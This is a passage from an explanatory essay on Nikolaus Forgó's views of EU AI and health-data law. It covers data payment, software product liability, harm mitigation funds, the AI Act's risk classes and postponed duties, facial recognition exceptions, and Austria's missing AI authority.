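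5. Taxes on data or on corporate profits can return some of the gains to people and communities without these effects.
6. Companies should therefore pay through taxes, and individuals should not sell their data.

The case for payment starts from fairness, since a company that earns money from someone's medical history would have to pay for any other raw material. Many people agree that payment is fair. In a small Saudi survey, *Perceptions of health data commodification in AI-driven healthcare systems in Saudi Arabia*, 92.86 per cent of respondents wanted compensation for commercial use. Only about 42 people can have answered, because the two who disagreed made up 4.76 per cent. Payment also respects the wishes of the poor person whom the argument against payment is meant to protect. If she already gives her data away in return for an app, a ban on payment leaves her with less money and no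 more privacy.

Prainsack and Forgó answer that taxes can return the money without tempting anyone to sell their data. Taxes address the company's unearned profit, but they do less for the person who would like to decide for herself. This position therefore depends a good deal on the other parts of data solidarity, especially the bans on harmful uses. If a company may still collect her data without paying, the inequality in premise 2 already exists.

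The size of the payment also matters. *Present value of future health data* reports an estimate that one person's data are worth about ten US dollars a year to a social media platform. Few people would give up their privacy for that or consider it fair payment. In the experiment in *Pricing through health apps generated data*, the price of sharing all one's health-related data with a university was much higher, at 145.66 euros a month, or almost 1,750 euros a year. Pharmaceutical companies would have to pay 92.15 euros a month more than that. Such sums would put real pressure on a poor household to share its data. Larger payments are therefore both fairer and more coercive, which supports Prainsack and Forgó.

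People agree less when they have time to discuss the matter. The cancer patients whose deliberations are described in *Policy Preferences Regarding Health Data Sharing Among Patients With Cancer* ranked payment low overall. One participant thought it was about time patients got a share, while another found it "icky" to put a price on a person.

### Product liability and the withdrawn directive

The selected publications on Forgó's University of Vienna profile include none on civil liability for AI. That law is changing this month. Under EU product liability law, which dates from 1985, a manufacturer must compensate people injured by a defective product, even if the manufacturer was not careless. Austria's Product Liability Act of 1988 defines a product as a movable physical thing, including energy, so lawyers have long disputed whether it covers software that is not supplied on a physical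 medium.

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 ends this dispute by defining software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. Compensation covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data.

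Information alone is still not a product. The Kronen Zeitung advised readers to leave grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction and sued the publisher. In 2021 the Court of Justice held that wrong advice does not make a newspaper a defective product. The same would probably apply to a printed medical guideline with a mistake in it, whereas the new Directive covers software that produces a wrong diagnosis.

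Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date. Austria has to adapt the 1988 Act and has little freedom in doing so, because the Directive generally allows neither stricter nor milder rules. If Austria misses the deadline, a patient cannot rely on the Directive against a private manufacturer, but the courts must then interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

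Product liability does not cover a hospital or a bank that merely uses an AI system carelessly. The Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of September 2022 was meant for claims against such users, which depend on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. Under certain conditions, courts would also have presumed that the defendant's breach of duty led to the system's output, or its failure to produce one. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. National law therefore still governs these claims.

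### A missed tumour, in court and before a fund

Suppose that in 2027 a public hospital in Vienna buys new software that reads chest scans. The software marks a woman's scan as normal and the radiologist agrees. A year later another doctor finds a tumour that was visible on the old scan, and by then the cancer has spread.

If she sues the manufacturer under the new rules, she must prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them. The damage is whatever the delay made worse, not the cancer itself. The defect is harder to prove, because every diagnostic method misses some tumours. She has to show that the software was less safe than people are entitled to expect, for example because it overlooks far more tumours than the manufacturer stated. To prove causation, she must show that a correct result would have led to earlier treatment and that earlier treatment would have helped.

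The Directive makes her task easier. Once she has made her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence such as test results and system logs, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes a defect. The court also presumes a defect if the software broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned, for example by skipping half the images. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she may only need to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions, but it cannot reduce its liability to her by pointing to the radiologist's mistake. She can also sue the hospital under the Austrian rules on treatment errors.

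The patient would have to prove much less to get money from a harm mitigation fund. The white paper proposes national Harm Mitigation Bodies that receive complaints about data use, pass on what they learn and, in some cases, pay out money. The patient would have to show that she had suffered financial harm and could not get support elsewhere, but she would not have to prove wrongdoing or direct legal causation. The payment, however, would be support rather than compensation and need not match her loss.

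The model is Vienna's Care and Patient Advocacy, which already helps patients of the city's public clinics free of charge. For the patient in the example, it would request her files, have its lawyers examine them and try to negotiate a settlement. If that failed, or if she could not sufficiently prove malpractice, it could pay her up to 100,000 euros, compared with a limit of 20,000 in other Austrian states. The Advocacy also notices when several patients complain about the same doctor, and a body for data use could likewise notice when a program misses tumours in several hospitals. However, the Advocacy does not always get the files it wants, and the white paper names the Viennese Medical Chamber as one of the powerful bodies that have failed to comply with its requests. A new fund would matter more to the customer with the running shoes than to this patient, because the customer has no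 such body to turn to.

An obvious objection is that the fund could cost too much. Without some test of causation, anyone diagnosed late with cancer at a computerised hospital could apply, so the fund would need to require at least a plausible link between the harm and the use of data. The white paper does not specify how strong that link must be.

The white paper proposes that all data controllers in a country pay a percentage of their profits, or of their funding if they are non-profit. Under the GDPR, that would include village doctors and sports clubs, although the white paper says elsewhere that small data users should be spared extra burdens. A company that makes losses or books its profits abroad would pay little, however much harm it did. Large companies could also set up their own Harm Mitigation Bodies, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement that these bodies be independent.

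A fund may also weaken deterrence. If contributions depend only on profit, a careless manufacturer pays no more than a careful one, and patients who receive money quickly may not sue. Prainsack and colleagues want to keep lawsuits and add higher fines, which would help where someone has broken the law. For lawful but harmful uses, the fund could charge more to companies that attract many justified complaints, as accident insurers do with bad risks. But the fund would then have to establish which company had caused the harm, even though it was meant to spare people that question.

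## The AI Act: risk classes, missing benefits and unclear authorities

The AI Act is meant to prevent harm before compensation is needed. Forgó accepts that lawmakers have to act before anyone knows what AI will be able to do. But he criticises them for thinking a great deal about risks and hardly at all about benefits, and for leaving it unclear which authority is responsible when something goes wrong.

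### The four risk levels in December 2026

The overview in the European Commission's *AI Act* distinguishes four levels of risk. Most software belongs to the lower two.

| Risk level | Example | Consequence | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | A school uses cameras to read pupils' emotions | Ban | Eight bans apply since February 2025, a ninth since 2 December 2026 |
| High | A university uses software to mark entrance exams | Risk management, data checks, documentation, human oversight | Duties start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
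| Limited | A bank's chatbot answers customers | Disclosure that it is a machine | Applies since August 2026 |
| Minimal | A spam filter | No special duties | Nothing to apply |

The ninth ban covers systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, or images of child abuse. Providers of newer image and text generators have had to mark the output as artificial since August, and providers of older ones have had to do so since 2 December. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

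A system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that EU product law already requires an outside body to check, as with many medical devices. Or its use may be listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes hiring, education, credit and policing. Because the list describes types of use, nobody has to examine the particular system before it is classed as high-risk. A provider can avoid the classification by showing that its system does only a narrow task, such as finding duplicate applications, but it must document why.

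The Act does not cover military systems. In Universität Wien's *Transkript des Audimax Podcasts mit Anke Obendiek und Nikolaus Forgó*, a conversation apparently recorded in late 2022, Forgó imagined an American and a Chinese AI negotiating over nuclear weapons in a conflict about Taiwan. He said Europe's answer so far was a very long draft regulation that did not apply to military purposes, and that one could do it that way but didn't have to.

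The duties for the uses listed in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a separate law from the proposed changes to the GDPR, postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the amending regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the old deadline. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding duty, but the European standards bodies missed their deadlines of April and August 2025. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists one finished standard, on quality management.

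According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the omnibus also gives developers more room to process personal data when they look for bias and expands what the Commission's AI Office enforces. The Slovenian regulator notes in AKOS's *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted* that the risk-based approach is unchanged. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only delayed dealing with the problem. Forgó's criticism dates from 2024 but still applies, because the omnibus did not change what he criticised.

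### Two commentaries with similar titles

Forgó is credited on two English commentaries on the Act. He wrote *The EU AI Act* (Feiler, Forgó and Nebel, 2025) with Lukas Feiler and Michaela Nebel, his co-authors on the GDPR commentary. The 501-page book opens with an overview of the whole Act and then goes through the articles. It is aimed especially at businesses that need practical guidance. According to its abstract, it is unclear whether, and how far, the law can and should respond to AI.

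*The EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act* came out a year earlier, in November 2024, with Wolters Kluwer. Forgó edited it with Ceyhun Necati Pehlivan and Peggy Valcke, and more than eighty scholars, practitioners, judges and regulators contributed. A comment in the book on emotion recognition, for example, is the view of whoever wrote the chapter and should not be quoted as Forgó's. He criticises the risk-based approach himself in a short article with Barbara Prainsack and in an interview with Rudolphina soon afterwards.

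### Risks without benefits

Prainsack and Forgó (2024), in *New AI regulation in the EU seeks to reduce risk*, argue that a law concerned with risk alone could hinder new technology while failing to protect the public. The three-page article appeared in Nature Medicine. With the reasons Forgó gives in the interview, the argument can be reconstructed like this:

1. The Act sorts AI systems by the risk that legislators presume they pose.
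2. This sorting depends on guesses about the future and on ethical beliefs that few people have discussed.
3. The Act does not require anyone to assess how much good a system would do for the public.
4. A very useful high-risk system therefore carries the same duties as a useless one, and some developers may give up.
5. A low-risk system carries almost no duties, even if it is useless and the legislators have misjudged its risk.
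6. The Act may therefore hinder useful technology and still fail to protect the public.

The third premise is a little too strong. When the Commission adds a use to the high-risk list, it must consider the likely benefit to individuals and society, among many other factors. The Act also provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test systems under an authority's supervision. Under strict conditions, developers may reuse personal data there for certain projects in the public interest, such as detecting disease. But no provider has to show that its product benefits the public.

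Suppose a small company in Vienna builds software that spots collapsed lungs on X-rays, for district hospitals with no radiologist on duty at night. This is a high-risk system, and from August 2028 the company must meet all the duties in the table. The paperwork costs much the same whether five hospitals buy the software or five hundred, so it burdens small firms most. Yet some of these duties make the software more useful. If the company has to check whether its training images include enough elderly women, the software will probably work better for them. This check would still be necessary if public benefit were assessed, but the assessment could give the state a good reason to help pay for it, as data solidarity proposes. Any estimate of how many useful systems the Act will prevent is still a forecast, because the high-risk duties do not yet apply.

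According to Health Action International's *Five big medtech myths about medical AI debunked*, the AI Act wrongly puts health and wellbeing apps in the minimal-risk class. If such an app gave worthless daily tips to people who sleep badly, a user with depression might follow them for months and not see a doctor. The AI Act would do little about this, but other laws offer some protection. The GDPR covers the user's sleep diary, consumer law forbids false advertising, and an app that its maker sells as a treatment for insomnia is a medical device.

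The example also shows a weakness in the argument. If the app is dangerous, the legislators have underestimated its risk, and a better risk assessment would correct the mistake without considering benefits. If it is merely useless, it is hard to see why the law should interfere. So the missing benefit assessment explains how the Act might hinder good technology much better than how it might fail to protect people.

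Prainsack and Forgó do not side with companies that want fewer rules. Forgó told Rudolphina that lawmakers could have thought much more about how AI could serve the common good, and not only the interests of major companies. *Optimizing for happiness in EU technology policy to repay public subsidies* makes the related complaint that the public bears the main costs and risks of policies to encourage innovation without any guarantee of a benefit. Taking benefits seriously could therefore lead to stricter conditions for companies, at least those that take public money.

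### Ten coughing patients

When asked how AI could serve the common good, Forgó gave the example of ten patients with a nasty cough. Nine of the coughs are harmless. A doctor who sends everyone home without a chest X-ray misses the tenth patient, while one who X-rays everyone exposes nine people to radiation unnecessarily. Patients have to trust the doctor's choice without knowing how much risk the doctor is willing to take. A program could instead adapt to each patient's own attitude to risk, and Forgó considers this gain in autonomy one of the greatest potential benefits of AI.

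His idea separates how likely a serious illness is from how likely it must be to justify an X-ray, two questions that a doctor normally answers together. The first depends on medical evidence, and the second depends partly on how bad the patient thinks a missed illness would be compared with an X-ray. A patient who thinks it fifty times as bad should want the X-ray once the chance of illness exceeds one in fifty. A patient who thinks it only five times as bad should wait until the chance exceeds one in five. At Forgó's figure of one in ten, only the first patient should want the X-ray.

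Asked how transparent such decisions would be, Forgó answered that it may not matter so much to him how the AI reaches its decision as long as he has set the rule himself, for example that it should always send him for an X-ray in case of doubt. He added that prejudices in past data can distort the decision. This matters more than he allows, because the patient's rule works only if the program's estimate is accurate. If the software underestimates lung disease in young women, a young woman who chose a cautious rule will be sent home without an X-ray and believe that the software followed her wishes.

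Patients also do not make such decisions alone. EU radiation protection law requires a medical justification for every X-ray, and in a public health system other people pay for the examination and may wait longer for theirs. A doctor could simply ask patients how worried they are. The software would help most when the doctor has no time to ask or patients do not dare to answer honestly.

### Replies to the argument

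One could object to Prainsack and Forgó that nobody should trade fundamental rights against benefits. If hiring software discriminates against women, faster hiring for everyone else does not make up for it. This objection holds against a simple calculation that lets a large enough benefit outweigh any harm. But a law could first exclude systems that violate rights and then consider the benefits of the rest. European law also does not treat most rights as absolute. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows limits that are necessary and proportionate and serve a genuine public interest, so courts already have to look at what a measure achieves.

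Another reply is that the benefit of the X-ray software is already assessed under a different law. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires a manufacturer to show that a device's risks are acceptable when weighed against its benefits to patients. This is awkward for an article in a medical journal, because the gap is smallest in medicine, whereas hiring software has no equivalent regulation. Some of the gap remains even in medicine, since the manufacturer need not show that the health system gains from the device or that poorer hospitals can afford it. It is also unclear how the two laws fit together. If an opaque program finds more tumours than one whose reasoning a doctor can follow, medical device law may let the manufacturer justify the opacity by the benefit, but the AI Act does not clearly do so.

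Some legal scholars share the criticism but think that the EU can fix much of the Act during implementation. The Commission can issue guidelines on what counts as high-risk and change the list in Annex III, and it could give benefits more weight in doing so. This would help a little, but the Commission may remove a use from the list only if it no longer poses a significant risk and removing it does not reduce general protection. A system that is very useful but still risky, which is the case Prainsack and Forgó worry about, would have to stay on the list.

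### Live facial recognition

Police can connect cameras in a railway station to software that compares every passing face with a list of wanted people. Forgó uses this example to show how the Act's categories came about. He told Rudolphina that the first answer to whether Europe wants such systems was a clear no, but that a very long debate followed over whether it should really be no. He sums up the result as "We do not want this in Europe, unless we need it."

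The AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent a terrorist attack or another imminent threat to life, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes. A member state must first pass a law permitting such use. Police then need approval from a court or an independent authority for each use, though in urgent cases they can start first and apply within 24 hours. Searching old recordings is not banned but counts as high-risk.

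If 100,000 people pass through the station in a day and the software wrongly flags one in a thousand, it will produce about a hundred false alarms, perhaps while looking for a single suspect who may not be there. It will also have scanned everyone else. But most people would probably accept this for a day if it helped to find a kidnapped child.

The exceptions show that the legislators did weigh benefits here, at the expense of a fundamental right. Forgó sees good arguments on both sides and does not say which he finds stronger. He objects that the discussion reached only a few experts. The European Parliament did vote openly for a complete ban in 2023, before it agreed to the exceptions, and civil society groups campaigned against the technology for years. But their European citizens' initiative fell far short of the million signatures it needed, which rather supports his objection. Forgó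 also published an article on AI in law enforcement in 2023, during the negotiations.

### Which authority helps?

Forgó's other, more practical complaint is that the Act contains little on how it relates to the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms must deal with illegal content. As a result, neither people harmed by an AI system nor those who want to use one know which authority is responsible. He told Rudolphina that remarkably little thought had gone into this. In the earlier podcast, he had listed nine European digital laws and said that the left hand in Europe increasingly did not know what the right was doing. A phrase such as "subject to the GDPR" is very hard to comply with in practice, even though it is quick to write.

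Suppose a woman in Vienna discovers a fake nude video of herself on a large platform, and someone made it with an app that exists for this purpose. She may have to deal with several bodies:

- For the app, an Austrian market surveillance authority under the AI Act, or the AI Office in Brussels if the same company also built the underlying model.
- For the platform, KommAustria, which coordinates the enforcement of the Digital Services Act in Austria, or the Commission if the platform is very large.
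- For the use of her image, the Datenschutzbehörde.
- For the person who made the video, the police or a civil court.

Each of these authorities has a reason to exist, and a single authority would need to know about medical devices, credit scoring and pornography. But the woman needs one place that takes her complaint and passes it to the others. According to AKOS, the omnibus has divided responsibilities between supervisors more clearly, but this helps the authorities more than her.

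In Austria, the first authority on the list does not exist. The Act required every member state to name at least one market surveillance authority by 2 August 2025, along with a notifying authority, which approves the bodies that test high-risk products. In the summer of 2025, state secretary Pröll admitted that the government was late and promised a solution by the end of that summer (Januschewsky, *KI-Strategie Österreich*, 2026). A year later there was still no bill. Süleyman Zorba, digital policy spokesman of the opposition Greens, objected in July that victims of manipulative AI would have a right to complain from 2 August but no office to receive their complaints (Grüne, 2026).

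In early October 2026, the Austrian human rights organisation SOS Mitmensch wanted to complain about unlabelled deepfakes, but the service desk at RTR replied that there was no complaints office. In a second press release that month, Grüne (2026) pointed out that the government was meanwhile introducing its own AI systems in the federal administration without an independent body to check them.

Germany named its Federal Network Agency as its AI authority only in the summer of 2026, after a long struggle, according to Dr. Datenschutz's *KI-Aufsicht für Unternehmen*. The Greens therefore overstated its progress when they also held it up as a country that had settled the matter long ago. The article argues that data protection authorities usually matter more than the agency to companies that use AI. This makes Austria's failure somewhat less serious, since its Datenschutzbehörde can already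 act where personal data are involved. But it cannot enforce the duty to label deepfakes or take a banned app off the market under the AI Act.

On 21 November 2026, Pröll told Austrian radio that the negotiations were in their final stages and that he was confident of a result this year. News.at reports that the coalition had disagreed about the basic structure. The smaller coalition partner, NEOS, wants a single digital authority for everything, and Pröll wants to avoid hundreds of authorities that argue about who is responsible. Forgó described a similar problem in 2024, and the wish to solve it has contributed to the delay. The Greens would have built on the service desk at RTR, which would probably have been quicker.

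Forgó has followed Austria's digital administration for some time, and in 2023 he published a paper on the country's digital governance with Hutter and Serentschy. In the podcast he said that Austria had abolished its digital ministry for no noticeable reason, and he wondered whether the state secretary who replaced it, then at the finance ministry, had what an IT person would call a strategy. He wanted Austria to take an active part in European legislation and stop blaming Brussels for whatever is unpopular.

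### Europe's place in AI research

When Rudolphina asked him in 2024 what universities can contribute, Forgó called their position an enormous problem. He said that even large American universities could hardly compete in AI research any more, and that perhaps for the first time in the history of Western science, universities did not play a central role in a very important field. He concluded that regulation has to make private research serve the common good as well as shareholders, and that Europe, which does have competitive basic research, must remove whatever keeps it from turning that research into products.

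These aims can conflict, since every condition that protects the common good also costs a new company money. An assessment of public value might reconcile them if it were used to decide which projects deserve public help, but it would slow companies down if each had to pass it before selling anything. By June 2026 Forgó sounded no more hopeful. The Kronen Zeitung used his remark about the first league as its headline and introduced the podcast interview by writing that Europe lags far behind. The postponed deadlines give European companies more time to comply with the Act, but not computing power or investors.
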